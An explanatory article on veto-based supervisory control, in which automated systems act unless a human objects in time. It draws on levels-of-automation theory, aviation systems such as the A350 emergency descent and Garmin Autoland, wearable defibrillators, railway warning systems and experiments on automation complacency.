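# Veto-based supervisory control: automated actions that proceed when the human does not respond

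## Actions that go ahead unless someone objects

Veto-based supervisory control shares authority between an automated system and the person who oversees it. The system announces what it is about to do, gives the person a set time to stop it, and goes ahead if the person does not object. This design and close variants of it appear in combat aircraft, medical devices, air defence and, more recently, AI agents.

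When a pressure reading falls in a spacecraft cabin, the life-support controller might show the crew the message "valve leak, closing valve in 20 seconds". A crew member who thinks the message is wrong can press a button to keep the valve open. If nobody does, the valve closes after 20 seconds. Those 20 seconds are the veto window. Closing the valve is the default action, which is what the system does if the window ends without a response.

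Engineers use the term fault management for four steps: detecting that something is wrong, diagnosing the cause, choosing a recovery and carrying it out. By the time the crew reads the message, the controller has finished the first three. It has detected the pressure drop, attributed it to a leaking valve and chosen to close the valve. The button stops only the last step, but to decide whether to press it, the crew has to judge the diagnosis. A pressure sensor that had drifted out of calibration could produce the same message, and closing a sound valve might then cut off a supply that the crew needs.

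The crew here is exercising supervisory control. In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, Inagaki (2005) applies the term to systems in which computers run a process on directives from human operators, such as nuclear power plants, modern airliners and computerised factories. He takes his model from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, who divided the supervisor's work into planning, teaching the computer its task, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. Inagaki says people remain in such systems mainly because designers cannot foresee every event in a system's lifetime. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", who act as the backup in a failure and whose help is needed rarely and unpredictably. A veto design relies on such an operator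 to notice a wrong announcement and object before the time limit.

### The ten levels of automation

The usual scale for comparing veto designs with their alternatives comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulators. Most later papers print a condensed form. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it executes that suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a restricted time to veto before the computer executes it automatically. At level 7 the computer acts and then always informs the human, at level 8 it informs the human only on request, at level 9 only if it "decides to", and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. Sheridan's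 later nine-level version, in *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), also puts the veto at level 6.

The relevant levels here are 5, 6 and 7. In a level 5 design, called a consent design, the system proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves. The three levels compare as follows for the leaking valve.

| What the crew does | Level 5 (consent) | Level 6 (veto) | Level 7 (act, then inform) |
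|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes | Valve closes | Valve closes | Valve has already closed |
| Says no | Valve stays open | Valve stays open | Valve has already closed; the crew must reopen it |
| Gives no answer | Valve stays open | Valve closes after 20 seconds | Valve has already closed |

Consent and veto give the same result whenever the crew answers, although an approval may end the veto window early. If the crew doesn't answer (bottom row), the system does not act under consent but does act under veto. Level 7 gives the crew no choice, and neither does the intermediate level 6.5 that Inagaki and colleagues added, at which the system acts as soon as it has announced the action.

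The wording on the screen therefore does not determine which design an operator is working with. The scale's description of level 5 has no time limit, but a real system has to do something with a request that nobody answers. It can keep waiting or, after a while, treat the request as refused. If its programmers have set it to proceed after five minutes, it is a veto design with a five-minute window, even if the button is labelled "Approve".

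Other classifications make the same distinction under different names. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes a five-level scheme by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, in which the human concurs with the system's decision under "consensual" artificial intelligence and can only veto it under "monitored" artificial intelligence. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) distinguishes "Approval", where a subordinate cannot proceed until the supervisor agrees, from "Override", where the subordinate can proceed until the supervisor steps in.

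### What the scale leaves out

A level on this scale describes authority and little else. Miller points out that Sheridan's levels describe how human and automation relate to each other but hardly cover what each of them is doing. His own scheme adds two dimensions, the breadth of the task that the supervisor hands over and the resources that go with it. A controller that acts unless the crew objects is at level 6 whether it may close one valve or reconfigure the entire life-support system. The quality of its diagnostic routine doesn't affect its level either.

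Jamieson and Skraaning make a harsher criticism in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They argue that for complex work, designers cannot predict from the level of automation alone how well operators will perform. Only four of the 18 experiments in a meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues had used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning analyzed those four together with their own experiment, which used licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator. Most of the rank correlations between degree of automation and performance, workload or situation awareness were zero. Five experiments are weak evidence for a general conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning also accept that the levels may predict performance in simple laboratory tasks, though fault management in a plant or a spacecraft is more complex than that.

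They also report that some practitioners have not found levels of automation useful. According to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines wrote explicit levels into their cockpit policies and later removed them, because pilots switch autopilot, autothrottle and flight management functions on and off in combinations that don't fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker who had spent several meetings on the scale with his technical section asked whether anyone in the room found it useful, and nobody did.

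Sheridan has distanced himself from the use of his scale as a design rule. Shneiderman (2020), who proposes treating automation and human control as two separate dimensions, quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that the level descriptions "have been taken more seriously than were expected". In 2018 Sheridan wrote that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". Canellas and Haga (2020) cite this statement in *Unsafe At Any Level*, their attack on the levels now used for self-driving cars. Sheridan also wrote that a science of allocating functions between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective", in a comment that appears in EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

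The levels used to classify driving automation show what can go wrong when a classification doesn't specify what happens if the human does not respond. At level 3 of the scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body, the car drives itself and issues a request when it needs the driver to take over. The system then disengages after an appropriate time, even if the driver has not responded, which leaves nobody driving the car. The definition is based on the expectation that the driver will respond. Inagaki and Sheridan (2018), in *A Critique of the SAE Conditional Driving Automation Definition*, concluded that it is incomplete and that at least one level is missing from the scale.

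"Level 6" is a useful name for a rule about who decides. Whether the rule is a good one depends on the quality of the diagnosis, the time available and what operators do in practice, so the level alone is a poor guide.

### Overrides, alarms and dead-man's switches

People often confuse a veto, which comes before an action begins, with an override, which comes after. Miller's "Override" category covers both, because the subordinate may have to wait for an agreed period before acting or may start and accept interruption. Similarly, some human-factors authors use "management by exception" to mean that the operator can stop an action beforehand, while others use it to mean that the operator can reverse it afterwards.

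The difference between a veto and an override matters in practice because an operator who overrides takes over a process already in motion. Miller warns that a late intervention may make the system unstable, and one of Inagaki's accident cases shows how. In 1985 the rightmost engine of a Boeing 747 failed at 41,000 feet near San Francisco. The autopilot counteracted the yaw by lowering the left wing, without showing the pilots how much it was correcting. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet. He had the authority to intervene but lacked a moment when he could do so without harm, which a veto window provides if it is long enough to use.

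An alarm with no action attached differs from veto-based control because the system does nothing further if the human does not respond. The traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) in airliners selects a climb or a descent and displays it, but the pilot has to fly it. The enhanced ground proximity warning system warns the pilot roughly 20 to 30 seconds before a predicted conflict with terrain, and it does not move the controls either. Both systems' warnings can be loud and urgent, with timing that resembles a countdown, but the aircraft stays on the same course if the pilot ignores them.

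A dead-man's switch, by contrast, acts only because the operator has stopped responding. A train driver has to keep a pedal down, and the brakes come on when the pedal comes up, since the driver may have collapsed. The switch involves no diagnosis of the train or the track for the driver to accept or reject, whereas a veto design starts from a claim about the process, such as "valve leak", that may be true or false however alert the crew is.

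Some systems fall between the two. The automatic ground collision avoidance system for combat aircraft, Auto-GCAS, gives a "pull-up" warning when it predicts a crash into terrain. It does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard, but takes control and flies the recovery if the pilot does not respond. Inagaki classes this as a move from level 4 to level 6. In his description, though, the pilot prevents the computer from acting by doing what it recommends, whereas the crew in the valve example prevents it from acting by disagreeing. Auto-GCAS also combines a prediction about the aircraft with an inference about the pilot. Its success is weak evidence for designs in which the operator's task is to catch a wrong diagnosis.

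### Right and wrong proposals, stopped or not

An announced action is either right or wrong for the actual fault, and the operator either stops it or lets it proceed, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operator stops it | Nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal is right | Wrongful veto: the leak continues | The valve closes and the leak ends |
| Proposal is wrong | The sound valve stays open | Missed veto: the sound valve closes |

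A missed veto is a wrong proposal that takes effect because nobody stopped it in time. A wrongful veto is a correct proposal that a person stops. Both count as joint failures of the human and the machine, but their consequences can differ greatly in severity. A slow leak may leave hours for a second attempt, while a closed oxygen line may not. Sorting real events into the four cells (correct or wrong proposal, vetoed or not) requires knowing the true fault, which makes measurement difficult.

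The table also shows the central difficulty of the veto design, the default-action problem. Under consent, a wrong diagnosis such as "valve leak" can cause harm only after someone approves it, whereas under veto it can cause harm if the operator is absent, busy or puzzled and does not respond.

Suppose the operator answers a share *r* of wrong proposals in time and correctly rejects a share *d* of those. Under consent, a wrong proposal takes effect only if the operator approves it, so the share that takes effect is *r*(1 − *d*). Under veto, unanswered proposals also take effect, so the share is *r*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *r*). With invented figures of 80% answered and 90% of those rejected, 8% of wrong proposals take effect under consent and 28% under veto, a difference equal to the 20% left unanswered.

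When the proposal is right, the same 20-point difference favours the veto design. If the operator answers 80% of right proposals and accepts 95% of those, consent carries out 76% of them and veto 96%. This is the reason for building veto systems, and it is a serious one. Inagaki, citing his own mathematical work, argues that safety may sometimes require level 6 or higher. His example is an engine failure during take-off. He argues that the pilot should have authority well below the speed at which they must commit to flying or stopping, but that the computer should have it close to that speed if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.

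Inagaki also discusses the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The pilot responded to a terrain warning by pulling up with full thrust, but did not retract the speed brakes, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki thinks automatic retraction could have prevented the accident. The pilot had failed to notice that the brakes were still out, and a system that waits for an instruction responds to that oversight as if it were a decision to leave them out.

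The arithmetic above assumes that operators answer equally often and judge equally well under both designs, which may not be true. A person who must press a button before anything happens may answer more often, or may start pressing it without looking. The calculation also assumes that right and wrong proposals are equally likely to go unanswered. In fault management, wrong proposals may well go unanswered more often, because an unfamiliar fault can mislead the controller and occupy the crew at the same time. Sheridan observed in 2014 that people need time to work out what has gone wrong and recover control, "in some cases much longer than the system designers expect".

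## What an operator's silence can mean

A crew will stay silent if it has checked the diagnosis and agrees with it, or if it needs longer than the 20-second veto window to work out what is wrong. The life-support controller in the valve example cannot distinguish between these cases because it receives only the absence of a button press, so it closes the valve in both. At least four situations produce that absence.

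| Kind of silence | What happened during the 20 seconds | What it adds to the diagnosis "valve leak" |
|---|---|---|
| Checked agreement | The crew compared the message with another gauge and found it correct | An independent judgement that the leak is real |
| Unchecked agreement | The crew read the message and trusted it | Nothing beyond the controller's own readings |
| No decision yet | The crew did not see the message, or was still comparing gauges | Nothing; a hard puzzle may even point to a wrong diagnosis |
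| Inability to respond | The crew was unconscious, or could not reach the button | Nothing, unless the fault itself disables people |

An operator's silence adds a second opinion only when the operator has checked the automated controller's diagnosis and agrees with it. Operators may also stay silent because they agree without checking, as has happened many times in laboratory experiments with automated diagnosis, or because they haven't finished thinking. In both of those cases, the decision rests on the controller's diagnosis alone. The event log reads "not vetoed" in all three cases, so an investigator cannot use it to show that anyone accepted the action.

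Unlike the other reasons for silence, an operator's inability to respond changes what the system should do. A system that requires consent would wait indefinitely for an unconscious crew to approve an action. Some designers have therefore built systems that treat silence as a sign of incapacity, and these are the best-documented veto designs in service.

### The Airbus A350's emergency descent

Airliners cruise at roughly 30,000 to 45,000 feet, where the air holds too little oxygen for people to breathe. A pressurised cabin normally keeps them at the equivalent of 6,000 to 8,000 feet. If the pressure fails, the pilots have to put on oxygen masks and descend. According to Airbus' *Safety Innovation #9*, their time of useful consciousness, which is how long they can act effectively without extra oxygen, may be 15 seconds or less, depending on the altitude.

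Airbus cites as background the 14 August 2005 crash of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 carrying 121 people. The pressurisation system failed a few minutes after take-off from Larnaca in Cyprus, and the crew did not notice. The aircraft continued climbing to about 33,000 feet while those on board lost consciousness. The autopilot kept it flying until the fuel ran out, and it crashed near Marathon, north of Athens. The pilots had the authority to descend at any time, but the fault had left them unable to do so.

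The A350's automatic emergency descent works as follows:

1. The cabin pressure falls below a set limit.
2. The aircraft warns the crew on the primary flight display, the screen that shows speed and altitude, and starts a countdown.
3. The crew can stop the sequence by cancelling the warning or taking manual control. They can also start the descent themselves by pressing a button and extending the speed brakes.
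4. If the crew does not react within 15 seconds, the autopilot begins a rapid descent. An aircraft that was following its programmed route first moves about three nautical miles to the right of it, whereas one that was holding a heading chosen by the pilots continues straight ahead.
5. The aircraft descends to 10,000 feet, or to the minimum safe altitude over the terrain plus a margin if that is higher. Its transponder broadcasts 7700, the general emergency code.

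The 15-second figure comes from Airbus. *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"; Inagaki, 2018) describes a countdown of about ten seconds and puts the system at level 6. The route and target altitude come from *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a working paper for the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations (IFATCA), which took them from an aviation website, not the manufacturer. A FlightGlobal report from the design stage gives a similar sidestep (2.75 nautical miles) and the same two ways of cancelling.

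Silence is good evidence of oxygen starvation here because the fault that sets off the alarm also stops people from answering it. Few healthy pilots would let the countdown run out. They would normally want to start the descent at once, or cancel it if they knew the pressure reading was wrong.

Some might be busy, though, because putting on masks and establishing communication take up part of the same 15 seconds. An answer also does not prove that a crew is well. Pilots who are partly starved of oxygen could cancel a warning without understanding it, and the system would then treat them as fit. This is more likely with a gradual loss of oxygen, like the one during the climb from Larnaca, than with a sudden one, because people's judgement deteriorates before they lose consciousness.

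### How much a silence proves

The strength of the evidence depends on how often a healthy crew says nothing. Let *i* be the share of alarms that find the crew incapacitated, and *s* the share of alarms to which a fit crew gives no response. If an incapacitated crew never responds, then the probability that a silent crew is incapacitated is

*i* / (*i* + (1 − *i*)*s*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the crew is incapacitated in 5% of alarms and that a fit crew stays silent in 2% of the alarms it receives. Out of 1,000 alarms, 50 would go to an incapacitated crew, and all 50 would be met with silence. A fit crew would receive the other 950 and stay silent in 19 of them. The crew would therefore be incapacitated in 50 of the 69 cases of silence, or about 72%.

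If fit crews stay silent half the time, 475 of them are silent along with the 50 incapacitated crews. The probability that a silent crew is incapacitated then falls to about 10%, even though the alarm and the countdown are the same. The rarity of real emergencies matters just as much, as the last row of this table shows.

| Alarms that find the crew incapacitated | Fit crews that stay silent | Probability that a silent crew is incapacitated |
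|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 72% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% |

A 10% probability that a silent crew is unconscious might still justify a descent, because descending needlessly does much less harm than leaving an unconscious crew at altitude. This justification depends on comparing the two harms, and the designer would be wrong to defend the descent by claiming that silent crews are usually unconscious.

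The same method can be used to check whether silence supports the diagnosis. Suppose that half of the 1,000 pressure alarms come from faulty sensors, and that all 50 incapacitated crews are among the 500 real losses of pressure. If fit crews are silent 2% of the time, 59 of the 69 silences occur during real losses of pressure and 10 during sensor faults. Silence therefore raises the probability of a real pressure loss from 50% to about 86%.

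In the valve example, it could do the opposite. A slow leak does not knock anyone out in 20 seconds, so most silences come from crews who are busy or undecided. Suppose half of the "valve leak" messages are wrong, and the crew leaves 20% of the correct ones unanswered but 40% of the wrong ones, because the wrong ones come with confusing readings. Two thirds of the actions the system takes without an answer would then be based on a wrong diagnosis.

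### Conscious pilots who left the system in charge

On 20 December 2025, Garmin's Emergency Autoland treated two conscious pilots in Colorado as incapacitated. The system automatically chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops the aircraft. According to The Air Current, it was inspired by a 1999 Learjet crash that killed all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart. The Learjet's pilots had not answered controllers for nearly four hours, and investigators concluded that a loss of cabin pressure had incapacitated them.

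The Colorado aircraft was a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. It lost cabin pressure rapidly while climbing through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent system and Autoland then engaged automatically, although neither pilot was incapacitated. Autoland flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) calls this the system's first activation in service.

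On the way, the aircraft broadcast "pilot incapacitation" by radio. In one message, reproduced in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, it announced a landing in 19 minutes, so the pilots had plenty of time to intervene by pressing a button. IFATCA explains that after an automatic activation, Autoland gives the pilot about two minutes to cancel before it takes control, and the pilot can still disconnect it afterwards.

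The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says that the pilots deliberately left the system engaged because of cloud, mountains, active icing, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the all-or-nothing design of the emergency system. It also says that they were ready to take over if anything went wrong. If so, their silence meant that they had checked the situation and agreed, at least with the decision to land, while the aircraft was announcing that they were incapacitated. Another pilot flying nearby recorded one of them talking on the emergency frequency, which is independent evidence that they were conscious. The account of their reasons comes only from the company. When The Air Current published its report, the pilots had not spoken publicly and the US Federal Aviation Administration was still investigating.

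The mistaken inference did no harm on this flight, but Garmin and the regulator had judged the system safe on the assumption that the pilot was incapacitated. Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that a flight that has lost its crew is unlikely to end well. An automatic landing therefore only has to be much better than a probable crash, and Garmin could certify Autoland to lower reliability standards than large airliners' automatic landing systems. When two healthy pilots are on board, Autoland should be compared with a landing that they fly themselves. The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation.

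The assumption also shaped what the system allows a conscious pilot to do. Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again, and the manual's general description does not mention this. During the Colorado flight, the pilots could use only the emergency radio frequency unless they cancelled Autoland. Garmin had given more thought to keeping frightened passengers away from the controls than to what a supervising pilot might need. Straub says the company is learning from the event.

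### What air traffic controllers know about a silent crew

An air traffic controller has to interpret the silence too. Normally a crew in trouble reports the emergency by radio as soon as it occurs, and the controller moves other traffic out of the way. When an aircraft begins an emergency descent on its own, the crew may never make that call. IFATCA supports such systems because they are likely to save lives, but it asks how controllers will get enough time to keep other aircraft clear. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, has no standard message for an aircraft under automatic emergency control.

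The systems also behave differently from one another. Dassault's business-jet version turns 90 degrees to the left and descends to 15,000 feet, whereas the A350 moves a few miles to the right of its route. Over the North Atlantic, pilots are supposed to descend midway between the organised tracks, while in Europe they should turn away from their route before descending. IFATCA argues that controllers cannot be expected to remember every manufacturer's design, and proposes in a draft policy that automatic systems follow the same procedures as pilots.

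A controller who sees the emergency code 7700 knows that something is wrong but not whether anyone on board can reply. At a December 2025 meeting of SOLO, a European research project on the incapacitation of single pilots, participants suggested a separate code for an incapacitated crew. This code would help only if the aircraft had identified the crew's condition correctly, and in Colorado it would have repeated the error in the radio message.

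SOLO's advisory meetings have given no definitive answer on who is responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others while it chooses its own path. IFATCA believes that controllers should not give the aircraft instructions and expect it to comply, and that without common standards and training, controllers should not be held accountable if separation is lost.

### When the right action does not depend on the reason

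The reason for the operator's silence matters less with Auto-GCAS, the fighter aircraft system that takes over when the pilot does not respond to a "pull-up" warning. The pilot may have blacked out in a hard turn, become disoriented or been concentrating on a target, but in each case the aircraft is about to hit the ground and should pull up. Silence does not signal agreement here, because a pilot who had checked the prediction and agreed with it would already be pulling up.

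Auto-GCAS can therefore work whatever the reason for the pilot's silence, provided that its prediction of a crash is correct. The valve controller lacks this advantage. If a crew is silent because it is busy with a confusing fault, the silence doesn't show whether closing the valve is right, and the controller may be wrong about the fact that the action depends on.

### A button that tests for consciousness

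The wearable cardioverter-defibrillator provides far more data on silence than the aviation systems do. Doctors prescribe this vest to patients who may be at temporary risk of sudden cardiac death. Electrodes monitor the patient's heartbeat. If the device detects a dangerous rhythm, it warns the patient and then gives an electric shock unless the patient presses the response buttons.

*High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* (Kovacs, Burri and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps before the device delivers a shock. The device takes five to six seconds to recognise a suspicious rhythm and another ten to confirm it. It then vibrates, sounds a siren and tells bystanders that a shock is coming. The shock can come no sooner than 30 seconds after recognition. *The wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* (Reek, Burri and colleagues) gives a median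 time of about 45 seconds from the start of the rhythm to the shock.

The patient has to press and hold two buttons on opposite sides of the monitor at the same time. If the patient lets go, the warnings continue towards a shock. Holding the buttons gives continuous evidence that the patient is conscious, because a patient who faints will release them. A single press of a cancel button would only show that someone was awake at that moment.

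Patients can hold off a shock without diagnosing their own heart rhythm. Some do so when the device has mistaken electrical noise for an arrhythmia. Others have real ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers and can be fatal, but are well enough to respond. In WEARIT-II, an earlier registry, patients stopped treatment in 90 of 120 sustained episodes of ventricular tachycardia, according to *Multiparameter Monitoring with a Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator*.

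The European successor to that registry provides real cases for checking the reasoning about silence. *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* reports on 781 patients. The patients held off shocks in 47 episodes of fast heart rhythm. Of these, 24 were sustained ventricular tachycardias and 23 came from the upper chambers of the heart, for which the device is not meant to give a shock. The device gave a shock in 15 other episodes, correctly in 13 and wrongly in two.

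The device had therefore correctly identified a dangerous ventricular rhythm in 37 of these 62 episodes, or 60%. Among the 15 in which nobody stopped the shock, it was right in 13, or 87%. A correct diagnosis was more likely when the patient didn't respond, as expected, because the condition itself can make the patient faint. Fifteen episodes are too few for a precise estimate. The diagnosis was right in 24 of the 47 episodes where patients pressed the buttons, so a press was weak evidence about whether the device was right.

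Inappropriate shocks, given for a rhythm that does not call for one, are rare in all the large studies. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) compiles the results of VEST, the only randomised trial of the device among the studies here, and of SCD-PROTECT, a German study of almost 20,000 patients. *Wearable cardioverter-defibrillator in patients with a transient risk of Sudden cardiac death* (Garcia, Combes and colleagues, 2020) reports on the French registry, WEARIT-France. *Therapy duration and improvement of ventricular function in de novo heart failure* covers the Heart Failure Optimization study.

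| Study | Patients with the device | Received an appropriate shock | Received an inappropriate shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEST | 1,524 | 20 (1.3%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| WEARIT-France | 1,157 | 18 (1.6%) | 8 (0.7%) |
| WEARIT-II-Europe | 781 | 10 (1.3%) | 2 (0.3%) |
| SCD-PROTECT | 19,598 | 1.3% | 105 (0.5%) |
| Heart Failure Optimization | 1,300 | 7 (0.5%) | 9 (0.7%) |

Appropriate shocks are rare too, so these percentages of all patients are less reassuring than they look. In VEST, almost one in three patients who received a shock received an inappropriate one, assuming no patient had both kinds. In the Heart Failure Optimization study, the inappropriate shocks outnumbered the appropriate ones recorded in the first 90 days. De Sensi and colleagues also stress that an appropriate shock does not necessarily mean a life saved. Six of the 20 VEST patients who received one died within 90 days.

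False alarms are far more common than false shocks. *Prevention of Early Sudden Cardiac Death after Myocardial Infarction* reports that the VEST devices gave 57,451 alarms, and that 97.5% of the automatic alarms in an Austrian registry were inappropriate. The buttons did not necessarily prevent a shock in every such case. Kovacs and colleagues counted 10,653 alarms among 456 Swiss patients, and in 72% of the alarms the detected rhythm lasted less than 30 seconds, too short for a shock. Of the 2,996 longer recordings, 91% were artefacts, signals that did not come from a heart rhythm. None of the Swiss patients received an inappropriate shock.

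Garcia and colleagues found that patients in the French registry used the buttons to stop the shock in 95.4% of false detections. All eight inappropriate shocks occurred when the patient had not used the buttons. Every patient had completed a standard training programme and a further practical lesson from the manufacturer's technician, so the 95.4% figure applies to people who knew what the alarm meant and what to do.

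It is harder to establish why the remaining patients did not press. The French investigators attributed six of the eight shocks to signal artefacts, one to a fast rhythm from the heart's upper chambers, and one to a ventricular tachycardia that stopped just before the shock. Those causes explain why the alarm went off, but not why a patient who was presumably conscious let it run.

The way patients use the device suggests some possible reasons for their silence. The French patients wore it for a median of 23.4 hours a day, so some alarms must have come while they were asleep. If a patient presses only one button or lets go too soon, the device responds as if the patient were unconscious. Reek and colleagues estimate that about 5% of patients who receive a prescription are unable to handle the device properly and safely, and *Sudden cardiac death while waiting* stresses the need to select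 patients who can follow the instructions. Among the four silences, these would all be failures to notice or to respond correctly, not agreement to the shock.

A 95% success rate should not be carried over to fault management, because the patients only had to show that they were awake, which they could do without knowing anything about the heart. An astronaut deciding about a valve has to work out whether the controller has diagnosed the fault correctly, which requires much more than being awake.

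### Drivers who cancel warnings by habit

Frequent false alarms might teach defibrillator patients to press the buttons without thinking. That habit is dangerous on a railway, but it would do limited harm to these patients, because a patient who presses from habit is still conscious and lets go if they then faint.

Britain's Automatic Warning System sounds a horn in the driver's cab as the train approaches a signal that is not green. The driver then has a few seconds to veto automatic braking by pressing a button, which stops the horn and leaves the driver in control. If the driver does nothing, the train brakes by default.

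This arrangement protects an unconscious driver well, but not one who is awake and has not taken in the signal. The same horn sounds for a yellow signal, which calls for caution, and a red one, which means stop. On a busy line, a driver following a slower train can pass one yellow signal after another, each time cancelling the horn and properly driving on. After enough repetitions, the driver can press the button before thinking about the signal.

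The press is then almost no evidence of what the driver has seen. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a driver misses or misreads one red signal in 1,000 and cancels the horn every time, whether or not he has noticed the signal. Among the red signals at which he pressed the button, the share missed or misread is still one in 1,000. Pressing the button does not make an error less likely, but it prevents the automatic brake from stopping the train when he has missed or misread the signal.

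On 5 October 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided with an express, killing 31 people. The warning system was working, and the driver had cancelled the horn at the red signal. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that he had probably believed the signal allowed him to proceed, since it was hard to see and the sun was low. He died in the collision, and nobody can tell from the button press whether he cancelled the horn out of habit or after misreading the signal.

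Inagaki explains that when Japan's ATS-P train protection system calculates that a train is going too fast and may run past a stop signal, it sounds a warning and applies the emergency brake at the same moment, without waiting for the driver to press a button. He places it at level 6.5, where the driver has no opportunity to veto. The system can do this because it compares the train's speed with the signal ahead, which provides evidence of danger that does not depend on the driver's response.

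## Experiments with automated fault diagnosis that fails or is wrong

A train driver can check a warning by looking at the signal, but the crew in the valve example has to work out from several readings whether a valve is leaking or a sensor has drifted. Psychologists have used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, to study how well people diagnose such faults. In one experiment the automated support sometimes failed completely. In others it worked well for a while and then named the wrong fault.

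Researchers call over-reliance on automation complacency when people monitor or check a system too little, and automation bias when they follow its advice without properly weighing the other available evidence. Either can lead to a commission error, in which a person follows wrong advice. A missed veto is a commission error if the operator read an incorrect diagnosis and accepted it, but not if the operator was unconscious or ran out of time.

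### A simulated life-support system

AutoCAMS regulates oxygen, nitrogen (which sets the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in a remote space capsule. It keeps all five within their target ranges without help until something breaks. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a version with nine possible faults, all in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem. The faults include defective sensors and valves that are blocked, leaking or stuck open, so they cover both explanations in the valve example.

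A fault unfolds as follows:

1. A master alarm comes on, and a counter shows how much time has passed since the fault began.
2. The participant looks for the cause. The tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stay hidden until the participant clicks on one, which opens it for 10 seconds.
3. The participant chooses a repair order from a menu.
4. The repair takes 60 seconds, and someone has to control the affected subsystem in the meantime. Unless an aid does this, the participant does it by hand.
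5. If the repair order was right, the alarm light turns green. If it was wrong, the light stays red until a correct repair is complete.

Hiding the readings makes the task more laborious, but it lets researchers see what people check. Each click leaves a record, so researchers can calculate what share of the necessary readings someone opened before accepting a diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues worked out beforehand which readings each fault required. The simplest faults needed two readings, and those of medium complexity needed three or four. For the hardest, two diagnoses remained possible after the participant had opened the two necessary readings. To tell them apart, the participant also had to intervene in the system twice, for example by changing a setting and watching what happened.

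Participants also record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and click on a "communication link" icon that appears about twice a minute. These side tasks matter because complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, according to Raja Parasuraman and Manzey's review of earlier research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

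### When the support disappears

*Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared three levels of support on an earlier version of the task. At the low level, a computerised guide helped the operator search for the fault. At the medium level, an expert system supplied a diagnosis and recommended a recovery, which the operator carried out. At the high level, the expert system also carried out the recovery.

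The abstract describes the high level as "subject to operator approval or veto". According to Manzey and colleagues, the system acted unless the operator vetoed the action within a fixed time. This puts the system at level 6, like the life-support controller with its 20-second countdown.

When the support worked, operators diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and reported a lower workload. In 10% of the trials, it failed completely. Operators then took longer to identify faults, and they slowed down more at the medium level than at the high level. Lorenz and colleagues had not expected this difference. Many researchers thought a medium level would leave operators better prepared for a failure because it kept them more involved in the work.

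Lorenz and colleagues found an explanation in the records of what operators had looked at. At the high level of automation, operators did not have to carry out the recovery and used some of the time this saved to examine the fault, so they understood the faults better when the support failed. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that a designer need not always choose a lower level of automation to keep operators aware of what is happening, provided that the display lets people gather information efficiently.

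This suggests that operators use the veto window to check, which would favor veto designs, but Manzey and colleagues object that the levels also differed in time pressure. An operator at the medium level could finish sooner by checking less, whereas an operator with a fixed veto window had to wait for the recovery anyway and lost no time by opening another gauge. The extra checking may therefore have come from the enforced wait rather than from having less manual work. Participants also improved strongly with practice, which makes the differences between the levels harder to interpret.

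The objection is serious for anyone drawing a general conclusion about high levels of automation. It matters less to a designer considering a veto design, because the fixed wait is part of that design. If the wait and the veto together make people check more, the designer gets that benefit whichever one causes it. But the designer needs to know the cause before changing either one. If it is the wait, a consent design that ignores approvals for the first 20 seconds might produce just as much checking, and it would not act when nobody answers.

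Manzey and colleagues describe the 2002 result inconsistently. In their introduction, they say the veto aid led to better performance after a failure, but in their discussion, they cite the same experiment as agreeing with their own evidence for medium levels of automation. They may have been referring to different measures, since diagnosing a fault and keeping the cabin stable are separate skills.

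Time pressure aside, the failures that Lorenz and colleagues tested could not show whether people catch a wrong proposal, because when the support failed completely there was no diagnosis to reject and no announced action to stop. The operator had to diagnose the fault unaided, which can also be difficult. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, another experiment with simulated process control, participants dealt with several routine faults and then lost their diagnostic aid during a new one. Their diagnosis and management of the fault were significantly worse.

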